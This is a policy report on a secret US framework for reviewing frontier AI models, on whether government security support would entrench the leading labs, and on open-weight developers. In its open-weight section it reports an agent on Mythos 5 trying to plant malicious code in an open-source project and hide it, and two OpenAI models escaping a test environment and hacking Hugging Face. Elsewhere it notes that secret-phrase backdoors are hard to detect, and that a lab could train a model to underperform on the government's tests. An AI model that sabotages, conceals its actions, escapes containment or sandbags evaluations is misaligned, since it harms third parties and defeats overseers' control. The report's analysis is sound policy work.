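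One of those customers was Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for litigators. Its founder, Arthur Rothrock, says in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the directive gave no criteria, no end date and no way for a customer to ask for its access back. Anthropic said publicly that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Rothrock says a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reportedly had the same capability and stayed on sale.

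The Commerce Department then allowed Mythos 5 back for about 100 organisations on an unpublished list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were fully available again by 1 July.

Legion had sued on 23 June but dropped the case once its access returned, so the court never decided whether the directive was lawful. There is some reason to doubt that it was. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the export-control rules fit the case, and notes that in 2025 the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

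OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI was under no public order to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

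### The August meeting

On Monday 3 August the White House said the framework was complete. The next day its Office of the National Cyber Director went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts the number at more than ten. A source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

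The White House chose not to publish the framework. Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). One official conceded that the text was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require publication.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from people briefed on the meetings, several of whom spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model must be closed-source (not open-weight), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that the text does not clearly define the last two conditions. This definition sounds broader than the one in the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities, because a model that helped someone design a biological weapon would also be a national security risk.

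During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Nolan adds that companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and that officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Secure storage is the closest the framework comes to security support, but it is unclear who provides it. If the government does, a participating lab gets up to a month of extra protection for a nearly finished model. If the lab does, the storage is a cost of taking part. Either way, it would not protect the weights during the months of training.

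Basic points were still unsettled a month later. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) lists open questions including how a company should approach the government, who can see the submitted models and what counts as a covered model. One source described that last definition as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean".

### Unequal information

Critics have made several complaints about this arrangement, and the remedies differ. One complaint is that only some firms have seen the rules. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. On 8 September Semafor reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked the White House to publish the text. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan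 (2026) says they argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing the rules.

The disadvantage is clearest in launch planning. Suppose two labs want to release similar models on 1 March, and both models are below the threshold. The lab that knows the standard goes ahead. The other may set aside a month for a review it does not need, or skip the review and worry about a 90-minute shutdown.

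Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, makes a similar point about investment. Chavez co-founds and funds AI companies, and previously ran data businesses under demanding privacy laws. Because those laws were public, founders could design companies to comply with them or start companies that helped others comply, which they can't do with a rule they haven't read.

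The gap may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, although the answer applies only to that model and may come late in its development. Second, the firms at the meeting don't seem to have received a precise definition. Their advantage probably comes more from a better idea of what officials want to see than from knowing a secret number. If the government published the text, outsiders would learn what to submit and on what terms, but they would not learn the threshold unless the government disclosed that too.

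Small labs may also have lost a source of information about how government evaluators work: the model assessments published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says that days after the President signed the order, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing them.

### Unequal access to officials

A small lab with a copy of the framework could still not know whom to ask about it. Gao reports that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together. A large company can approach all three. Nvidia's chief executive met both Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the President the week before the August meeting, according to Axios. Chavez points out that early-stage startups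 don't have government-relations departments.

It made sense for the government to start with the companies whose models were most likely to be covered, since a meeting with every AI startup would have achieved little. That is a fair reason to invite only a few companies to discuss how to review the next few models, but a weaker one when officials are settling rules that later entrants will also face. Officials could consult trade associations, as they did for the Section 9 list, and a public contact point with written answers to common questions would cost very little.

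Would-be trusted partners face the same problem. The government has since said that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber office. Officials apparently considered only companies on those lists, which gives the lab considerable influence over who gets early access. However, Legion was a paying Anthropic customer and was not among the 100 organisations that got Mythos 5 back early, and it still does not know why.

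### Discretion over every firm

Anthropic was as much an insider as any lab, but it still lost two models with 90 minutes' notice. Publishing the framework and opening the meetings to everyone would not have prevented this, because the Commerce Department acted under a different power.

It is hard to tell whether the department singled Anthropic out. The company was already fighting the Pentagon over contract terms, and Transformer could not tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. GPT-5.5 reportedly had the same capability, which also makes the decision look selective. But the government held back OpenAI's next model within weeks, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Rothrock complains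 that without published criteria an outsider cannot distinguish a fair decision from an arbitrary one, and this seems right whatever the motive was.

Critics aligned with each party say the result is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and the Center for American Progress made it later. Section 3 formally rules out a licence, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

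Critics point to how companies behaved. OpenAI held back a model when asked and released it widely once officials agreed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the discussions who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom Gao quotes, thinks a company could not really refuse once the White House had decided its model was a security risk.

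This is a fair description of June and early July. The period since August is harder to judge, because the public does not know whether officials have blocked or delayed any release under the finished framework, or whether any lab has declined to take part. Labs may also have commercial reasons to cooperate. De Mooy notes that a company can tell customers its model completed the government's review.

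The same worry would arise with security support. The NSA's director decides which models are covered and is also one of the four officials the President told in June to develop security partnerships with labs. A lab that relied on the NSA to test its defences might find it awkward to refuse the agency's request to delay a model, even if nobody linked the request to the testing.

### The reasons for secrecy

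The White House gave no real explanation in August and did not respond when Semafor asked for one. The official reasons came out through a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages later that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on 30 October the government withheld the framework and all the other records it listed, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

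Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it held back:

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
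| 28 messages telling labs which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

There is a strong national security argument for keeping the tests secret. If the questions got out, a lab could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and a hostile state could see which kinds of attack most worry the NSA. But Protect Democracy points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the framework. The exemption the government is using covers only properly classified material, which is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the text was unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it since then.

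The argument about business information is a good reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, because a lab's customer list is valuable to its rivals. But the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without identifying any customer. For example, a rule could require partners to run critical infrastructure and have a security team able to act on what they find.

The deliberation argument fits the draft order much better than the finished framework, because the privilege mainly protects advice given before a decision. The 2015 law mostly protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, so it is unclear why it would cover seven pages of the government's own procedures.

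Governments have often published their criteria without publishing their tests. De Mooy gives the example of US export controls, where officials have for decades published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, but kept their assessment methods secret. The previous federal threshold for AI models, 10²⁶ operations, was also public.

The main argument against publishing a threshold is that developers could stop just short of it. But secrecy doesn't prevent this if the government has told the leading labs what the threshold is, and if it has told nobody, no lab can take the rule into account when planning. A very exact threshold might also reveal too much, for instance by naming a type of system that the NSA believed a model could break into. The government could avoid this by publishing broad categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the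 time limits, and keeping the finer details classified. De Mooy proposes something similar, so that a developer could predict before a training run ends whether the government would want to review the model.

The government's reasons therefore justify withholding the test questions and probably the partners' names, but not the eligibility criteria for either developers or partners. Publishing those criteria would matter even more if an agency used the covered-model threshold to decide who received security support.

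In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on the exemptions.

### Whether smaller labs lost business

There is no public evidence that a smaller lab has lost a customer, contract or investor because of the framework. The claim that it favours large labs is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

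The most detailed account of harm is Rothrock's account of Legion, which is a customer of the labs rather than a competitor. Legion lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in the middle of four large projects. This harmed Legion, but it resulted from the export-control directive rather than the framework, and Rothrock does not quantify the harm. Legion's own customers kept their service because it had not yet launched a product that depended on the model.

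Chavez says that secret rules discourage investment in challengers but gives no figures either. In the same declaration, Chavez reports being about to finance two new AI companies, so the secrecy had not stopped all investment in startups. But the companies Chavez backs build on the leading labs' models, so their funding is weak evidence about investment in rival labs.

The leading labs have had the clearest losses so far. Anthropic had two models off the market for more than two weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for a full launch. A small lab without a covered model had neither problem and may have gained some of Anthropic's customers in June.

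The lack of evidence of damage is not very reassuring, because the framework is only four months old and a lab would struggle to prove why it lost a sale. Damage would probably show up first in procurement, if large customers began to require models that had been through the government's review.

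## Whether support would entrench the leading labs

Entrenchment is a lasting gain in the market position of leading firms that comes from a policy and not from better products. Critics fear it from several kinds of AI policy. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the view that a slowdown at the largest labs could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. The same worry about security support rests on four premises:

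1. Support lowers a lab's costs, or makes what it sells more attractive.
2. Labs without support compete with the supported ones for the same customers, staff and investors.
3. The gain is large enough to affect whether a new lab can enter the market or survive in it.
4. The gain lasts.

Support would entrench a lab only if all four conditions were true. No government has supported labs on a large enough scale to test this directly, so the evidence has to come from labs' spending, from calculations and from other industries.

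### What support is worth to a lab

Free security help saves a lab money only if the lab would otherwise have paid for it. Suppose a lab plans to spend $50 million on penetration tests, and a government team then does them for free. The lab can spend that money on research or use it to cut prices. If the lab had planned no tests, it saves nothing, and it gains commercially only if customers prefer a well-defended model.

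Some customers, such as defence agencies, insist on strong security, but others have little to judge it by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so buyers cannot compare labs by their record of thefts. Weight theft also harms the lab and the public more directly than the customer, although many of the defences against such theft also protect customers' data.

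Accepting help could even put a lab at a disadvantage. In Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 design, each enclave that holds weights occupies a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. They concede that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, which a rival with weaker security could still do.

The second premise is mostly true of frontier labs, which sell similar products to similar customers. It is less true of the many companies that build products on a lab's models, because they benefit when their supplier is secure. Tighter security could make hiring harder or easier. Strict vetting might drive foreign-born researchers to labs without it, but good protection might help a lab recruit people who worry about espionage.

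### Security costs and computing costs

The usual objection to the third premise is that the cost of computing already keeps most firms out, so security makes little difference. *Certified Safe* (2024) put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million, which it judged prohibitive for most firms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

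Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that established companies can also use their control of computing, training data, existing models and distribution to decide which AI developers succeed and which fail.

There are no comparable public figures for security. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars covers national SL5 facilities, not one lab's annual security spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that closing current security gaps would require substantial investment.

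Suppose a new lab needs $3 billion to develop a model and another $500 million to protect it, so that security adds a sixth to the cost. A firm that can raise only $200 million could not compete even with government support, but one that can raise $3.2 billion could build the model and would need help only to protect it. The computing objection is therefore right about most would-be entrants but wrong about the few well-funded challengers, who are the most likely to take business from the leaders. For Discovery Loop, the startup with $1.2 billion from investors, a $500 million security bill would use up more than 40% of its money in a year.

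The objection also fails for secure data centres, because they supply computing as well as security. If a government built one and let three labs use it below the market price, it would be subsidising the largest item in their budgets. Of all the forms of support, this is the most likely to affect the entry of new labs.

### How concentrated the market is now

Entrenchment would matter more in a market that a few firms already dominate. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

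Two recent estimates for AI models fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for the use of frontier models near 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts it at 2,086 for the first quarter of 2026, or about five equal firms, with the top four holding 81% of the market. It calls this "moderately concentrated", a label that fits the agencies' older threshold of 2,500 but not the one they adopted in 2023.

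The trend in concentration is clearer than its level. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the concentration index falls from 4,558 at the start of 2023, and OpenAI's share falls from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. High computing costs evidently did not stop every newcomer, and an early lead did not guarantee a lasting share.

A small advantage, such as a few free penetration tests, probably would not entrench the leading labs in a market that changes this quickly. But the rapid change also means that they are not entrenched yet, so a policy that did protect them from challengers would take away competition that exists now. Akimitsu cautions that high measured concentration can simply mean that the better firms have won.

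### A worked example

Whether support helps or harms a new lab depends on what would happen without it. Suppose high security costs any lab $500 million a year, and that an established lab has annual revenue of $40 billion while a new one has $1 billion. These figures are made up, but the difference in size is plausible. If the government requires both labs to have high security, it can deal with the cost in four ways.

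| Policy | Established lab pays | New lab pays |
|---|---|---|
| Unfunded mandate | $500 million (1.25% of revenue) | $500 million (50%) |
| Mandate, with 80% of the cost paid for both | $100 million (0.25%) | $100 million (10%) |
| Mandate, with 80% paid for the established lab only | $100 million (0.25%) | $500 million (50%) |
| Mandate, with published research that cuts the cost by 80% | $100 million (0.25%) | $100 million (10%) |

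An unfunded mandate would be a minor burden for the established lab but would probably put the new one out of business. If the government pays 80% of the cost for both, each lab saves $400 million, or 1% of the established lab's revenue and 40% of the new lab's. Supporting both labs is therefore good for competition if a mandate is coming anyway.

If the government pays only for the established lab's security, the new lab still pays the same amount to meet the mandate. The established lab is $400 million better off and may use the money to compete harder, but most of the harm to the new lab comes from the mandate. Critics of this policy therefore have at least as much reason to object to the mandate as to the support.

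Research into cheaper security gives the same result as paying for both labs' security, and it would help a third lab at no extra cost. Paying both labs directly would cost the government $800 million a year, plus $400 million a year for each additional lab. However, expecting research to cut the cost by 80% is optimistic, and the savings might take years to arrive.

Without a mandate, neither lab has to spend anything on security. Suppose some customers will buy only from a highly secure lab, and serving them would earn either lab $300 million a year before security costs. Neither lab will pay $500 million to earn $300 million. If the government covers 80% of the cost for both, each pays $100 million and gains $200 million. If it covers only the established lab, that lab still gains $200 million, but the new lab gets none of this business and misses out on $200 million, equal to a fifth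 of its revenue.

So selective support creates a gap between the two labs where there was none. Even a mandate with generous support for both leaves the new lab worse off than no policy, since it must spend $100 million on security that it could otherwise have spent on its model. Critics and supporters of public funding may accept every number in the example and still disagree, because supporters are comparing it with an unfunded mandate and critics with leaving labs alone.

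The example also exaggerates in two ways. It measures costs against revenue, but investors pay most of a new lab's bills, so a promising one could survive a year of spending half its revenue on security. It also assumes that a small lab needs to spend as much as a large one, which the experience of defence contractors partly contradicts.

### Raising rivals' costs

An established lab could profit from an unfunded mandate even though it has to pay for its own security. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (*American Economic Review*, 1983). A firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money immediately and may never recover it, but one that raises its competitors' costs can gain immediately, even if they stay in business. The competitors sell less or charge more, so the firm can raise its own price or take their customers.

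The firm's own costs may also rise. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the strategy is profitable, roughly, if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than its average cost. They point out that a compulsory product standard can exclude competitors at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

In the worked example, the mandate costs the established lab $500 million, or 1.25% of revenue. If the new lab's difficulties let the established lab raise prices by 2% without losing customers, it collects an extra $800 million and ends up $300 million ahead. If the government pays 80% of its security costs, it ends up $700 million ahead. This potential gain gives an established lab a motive to lobby for costly rules, although it may also support them because it believes in them.

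The theory has limits in AI. The established lab can't raise its prices if customers can switch to a foreign developer not bound by the rule, or to another large lab that meets it easily. With several large labs in the market, losing a small one might not change prices much. A security rule that prevents a catastrophic theft may be worth having even if it raises prices.

Selective support does the opposite, lowering costs for the labs that get it. Customers may benefit at first, because a lab with lower costs can charge less. They lose only if the supported labs later take advantage of weaker competition to raise prices or stop improving their products. A competition authority would therefore find it harder to object to the support than to the unfunded mandate, at least in the early years.

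### Equal offers and unequal use

A government can offer every lab the same help and still benefit some much more than others. To receive classified briefings, for example, a lab needs employees with clearances and access to a secure room of the kind intelligence agencies use. Mitch and colleagues note that Google and some other firms already handle classified data, while newer labs may lack the means to do so. Cleared employees also cannot tell most of their colleagues what they have learned, so a lab with only one or two cleared employees may struggle to act on a warning.

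Mitch and colleagues warn that giving a security team more information than it can process may crowd out what would have helped stop an attack. A weekly bulletin of 200 technical warnings might be useful to a company with a large team of analysts, but at a company with only two, reading it could take up time needed for repairs.

Hardware raises a similar problem. Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab needs to work with chip makers while they are designing a chip, because security features take years to develop and the lab cannot influence the design afterwards. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips will presumably get more attention from them than one that rents a few thousand. Even if the government paid every lab's security bill, the chips might still suit the largest customers best.

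But small labs are easier to secure in some ways, because they have fewer people to vet, fewer buildings to protect and less old software to replace. A vetting agency could check all 43 people at Discovery Loop faster than it could check one large department at Google. Lending a small lab a secure room and an experienced security engineer for a year might also do more good than lending them to a company that already had plenty of both. The government would have to plan for such help, because announcing that the service was open to everyone would not be enough.

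### The effect of an official seal

Government support can also act as a recommendation. A hospital or bank can't easily inspect a lab's defences, so it might reasonably assume that a lab the NSA works with is safer. That could be wrong. The government may have chosen the lab because its model is dangerous or because the lab asked first, and another lab may have reached the same level of security on its own.

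Some of the plans Mitch and colleagues describe would make such judgements public. Their industry-led plan includes a public register of certified models, and the compulsory SAFE-AI plan could include an annual "blacklist" of labs that broke the rules. A register can help competition if any lab can apply for an audit and get an answer quickly. A certificate would probably help an unknown lab more than a famous one, because customers have less other evidence about the unknown lab.

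The danger is greatest when only labs that have received help can realistically earn the seal, or when officials publish a list of partners that customers mistake for a list of secure labs. Agencies could keep the names of supported labs confidential and forbid those labs to advertise the support. They could separately publish the results of audits against a standard that every lab can read. Customers would then be better informed about labs' security, and would not take the government's choice of whom to help as an endorsement.

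### Small defence contractors

The closest American example of a security mandate is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets security levels for companies that handle sensitive defence information. Level 2, the middle level, requires many firms to pass an outside assessment every three years. In its 2024 rule for the programme, the Defense Department estimated what firms would spend on assessments and, at Level 3, the top level, on the engineering work for the strictest defences.

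| Estimated cost | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 outside assessment and yearly statements, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 engineering, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 engineering, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

The cost of a Level 2 assessment is nearly fixed, with a larger firm paying only about an eighth more than a small one. Each year it comes to about 1.7% of revenue for a firm with $2 million in annual revenue, compared with 0.002% for a firm with $2 billion. The estimate leaves out the cost of the Level 2 defences themselves, on the grounds that contractors already had to have them.

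The Level 3 engineering, by contrast, costs a larger firm about eight times as much as a smaller one, since there are more computers and people to protect. If the same were true of AI labs, the new lab in the worked example would pay $62.5 million instead of $500 million. That is 6.25% of its revenue instead of 50%, though still five times the established lab's 1.25%. Paperwork and audits seem to burden small firms most, while the cost of the defences depends more on the size of the firm.

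This carries over to AI only in part. A small lab's weights can be as valuable as a large lab's, and protecting them may require the same guarded building and isolated network, whose costs don't shrink in proportion to the lab's size. But staff vetting and the number of protected chips do grow with the company. The cost for a new lab probably lies between $62.5 million and $500 million, which is too wide a range to settle whether a mandate would drive it out of the market.

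There is also little evidence yet on how many contractors the rule will drive out, because the department began putting it into contracts only in November 2025. GAO found in 2021 that the number of small businesses receiving defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, although the value of their contracts rose by about 15%. That decline came before the certification took effect, which suggests that officials should not attribute any later fall in the number of small contractors to the security rule alone.

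### Banks that are too big to fail

Banks are a better guide to how government backing might affect investors. If lenders believe that a government will rescue a large bank but not a small one, they charge the large bank less interest, even if the government has made no promise. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated that in 2011–12 this belief was worth up to about $70 billion a year to the most important American banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area.

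Other evidence suggests that the advantage can disappear. *Large Bank Holding Companies* (GAO, 2014) compared the borrowing costs of large and small American banks using 42 statistical models. In all 42, large banks borrowed more cheaply than small ones in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis. For 2011 to 2013, more than half of the models found that large banks paid more. By then Congress had changed the law to make rescues less likely and had put stricter rules on large banks.

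In 2014, João Santos, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that large companies outside banking also borrow more cheaply than small ones, so part of the large banks' advantage comes from size. The gap was larger for banks, which suggests that the expected rescue mattered as well. An economist studying AI labs would also struggle to separate the effect of government support from existing advantages, because the labs most likely to get support are already the ones that investors like best.

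Suppose public support convinced lenders that the government would never let the established lab collapse, and the lab could therefore borrow $50 billion at an interest rate 0.3 percentage points lower. It would save $150 million a year, more than the $100 million it pays for security in the worked example. The new lab would save nothing, because lenders wouldn't expect the government to rescue it.

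But a promise to test a lab's defences gives investors much less reason to expect a rescue than a promise to repay its debts. A government could take custody of a failing lab's weights and still let its shareholders lose everything. Investors would be more likely to expect a rescue if the government had put several billion dollars into a secure data centre that only one lab used, or if the military depended on that lab's model. The bank evidence therefore applies mostly to large and exclusive forms of support, and has very little relevance to research grants or threat briefings.

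### How long an advantage would last

Penetration tests and threat briefings go out of date as labs change their systems and attackers change their methods. The advantage they give a lab is therefore short-lived unless the help continues. In a market where the leading firm lost about half its share in three years, a few months' head start in security would rarely determine which lab leads the market.

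The chips in a secure data centre lose value quickly, but the reinforced structure and the power supply lose value more slowly, as do security clearances and experience. For example, employees who have spent two years working with a state hacking team know things that a newcomer will take time to learn.

The timing of a mandate could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. For example, a government might help three labs prepare for SL5 from 2027 without requiring any lab to reach it. If a serious theft then led it to require SL5 in 2029 for every lab above a certain capability, the three would be ready within months. A fourth lab would have to start with construction and chip design, which take years, and couldn't lawfully train a competitive model in the meantime. The early support and the later rule would together exclude the fourth lab, even though no official intended that.

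Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI industry crash like those that followed the railway booms could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If a supported lab survived such a crash because of its lower costs or government connections and then bought its competitors, the resulting concentration would remain after the support ended.

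The argument that support would entrench the leading labs is therefore strong for exclusive access to a secure data centre, especially if a mandate follows, and weak for an occasional test or briefing. If the government imposed a mandate and paid every lab under it, entry would, if anything, be easier than under the mandate alone.

### Research that every lab can use

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to spend more of the money on general support. The software-proving methods that Nevo wants from DARPA are meant for organisations without specialist expertise, so they would help small labs in particular. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends work on hardware that protects weights even from top-tier attackers. If chip makers built this protection into their standard products, a new lab could buy it along with the chips.

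The results of government-funded security research have to be easy to get as well as free. Corrigan cites AT&T, which held a telephone monopoly and many valuable patents. In 1956 a settlement with the US government forced it to license more than 7,800 patents. Later inventions that built on them rose by 15% in fields outside telecommunications, and small and medium-sized companies accounted for a significant share of the new patents. Security research differs in that a hostile state can read it too, but most defensive techniques remain useful when the attacker knows about them.

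Standards and testing methods also cost little compared with buildings. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's essay, reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had an operating budget of $15 million, and estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks in the government's AI plan. That larger sum, not all of which would go to security, is about 0.2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

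Security research does not give a lab a secure building or background checks for its staff. If labs still need those, a government has to find a fair way to share them.

### Shared facilities on equal terms

A government-owned data centre could serve several labs, including new ones that could not build their own. Nevo proposes that the government run it in partnership with a company. If that company were itself an AI lab, it could give its competitors slow service or poor access, or learn what they were working on from their use of the machines. Economists call the first practice foreclosure, which means using control of an essential input to deny it to rivals. An operator that develops no frontier models would have less reason to do either.

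Charging every lab the same price would also not be enough to make the terms equal. A minimum rental of 50,000 chips, for example, would exclude most labs even though it applied to all of them. The operator could publish its prices and the order of its queue, let small tenants rent small amounts, and reserve some capacity for labs with no secure site of their own. It could also keep a secure meeting room in the facility, so that newer labs could attend classified briefings without building their own.

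A shared building that holds the weights of five labs is a more tempting target than a building that holds the weights of one, and a successful attack would do more damage. Strong separation between tenants would help, as would using several smaller sites, though smaller sites would require more guards and more construction. Even so, a small lab is likely to be safer in a single shared building than without one.

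### Designations that expire

An agency that has to limit a service to a few labs could at least offer it for a fixed term, like the two-year authorisations in RAND's SecureAI plan. Each lab would have to reapply when its term ended, and newcomers could compete for its place.

American financial regulation offers some evidence on whether officials take firms off such lists in practice. After the financial crisis, a council of regulators designated four non-bank financial companies as important enough to need extra supervision. The law required the council to review each designation every year. All four companies had shed their designations by 2018, including the insurer MetLife, which had gone to court over its own.

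But those companies had good reason to leave, because designation brought stricter rules. A lab that received free testing and cheap secure computing would fight to stay on the list. If officials had to decide at an annual review to remove a lab, they might seldom do so. It would be better for support to end automatically unless the lab showed that it still qualified.

Tests and briefings are easy to stop when a lab's support expires, but access to a secure data centre is harder to end because moving model weights out of the building can expose them to theft. An agency could let a lab that lost its place stay for a year at the full commercial price, which would give it time to move safely without using public money to compete.

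## What support would mean for open-weight developers

Open-weight developers publish their model weights, which most security support is meant to keep secret. It would seem odd for a government to pay to protect a file that anyone, including a hostile state, will soon be able to download.

US export policy followed this reasoning in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed companies to store the weights of powerful closed models in most foreign countries only if the data centre met strict standards for cyber, physical and personnel security, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule, which the Trump administration rescinded that May, exempted open weights. But open-weight developers also have assets they haven't published, which could interest a spy or saboteur.

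### What is left to protect

An open-weight developer keeps its model's weights private until release. If it finishes training on 1 March and publishes on 1 June, a thief who copies the weights in early March has them about three months before everyone else. Weights stolen from a closed lab may stay unavailable to others for years, so theft from an open-weight developer usually does less harm.

A cautious open-weight developer needs secure storage as much as a closed lab does while it is deciding whether to publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, proposes that a risk assessment should determine how openly a developer releases each model. If the assessment found that a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer would keep it closed, but this would achieve little if someone had already stolen it. A developer that decides against release needs secure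 storage for much longer.

Some companies publish the weights of only some of their models. In August 2026, Meta was withholding the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 but planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

A developer that publishes its weights can still keep secret how it produced them, including its training data, full code and training process, as Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) points out. How much developers keep secret varies. Public technical reports describe the main techniques that made DeepSeek's V3 model cheap, according to Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), so a spy would have less to find at DeepSeek.

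Sabotage can be worse for an open model than for a closed one. If a closed lab discovers a backdoor planted by tampering with its training data, it can replace the model for all its customers at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open weights concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also argue that openness lets many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. This is probably true of ordinary flaws, but less so of a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, since researchers have no reliable way to find one by inspecting the weights.

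Training code is vulnerable too, because it usually uses free software that outsiders maintain. MacCarthy reports that during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide its actions. Closed labs use much of the same software, so they share this risk.

Only open-weight developers have to worry about files they have already published. Many distribute their models through Hugging Face, a platform owned by another company. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models across the internet in five days, according to the Daily Signal. There were no reports of altered model files, but an intruder with enough access might replace a popular model with a doctored copy.

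A cheap defence against this is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights changes the hash. The researcher Burak Oktenli recommends in the Washington Examiner (*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, 2026) that the government encourage open-weight developers to provide hashes. A user who downloads a model can then calculate its hash and compare it with the developer's.

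A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the file was clean to begin with. The developer also has to post the hash somewhere an intruder can't change it. Once a user adapts the model, the original hash no longer applies.

### Which forms of support would help

The table applies the main forms of support to these needs. The entries are inferences from how each one works.

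| Form of support | Unreleased models and secret methods | Training data and code | Published files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research, tools and standards | Useful | Useful, especially tools for checking code | Useful, for example for signing files |
| Threat intelligence | Useful | Useful | Useful, as a warning of doctored copies |
| Penetration tests by state teams | Useful | Useful | Useful only if they include the hosting platform |
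| Staff vetting | Useful | Useful, as an insider could plant a backdoor | Little use |
| Government-owned secure data centres | Useful until release | Some use | No use |

Most kinds of support would therefore be worth having. The main exception is the secure data centre, which would also be awkward to use. To publish a model, a developer would have to move all of it out of a site designed to limit how much data can leave.

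Most of the possible eligibility rules would exclude hosting platforms. Hugging Face, for example, would not qualify on training compute or model capability, because its relevance here comes from distributing other developers' models. Government support limited to frontier labs would therefore exclude it, even though a penetration test there could protect the users of thousands of models at once.

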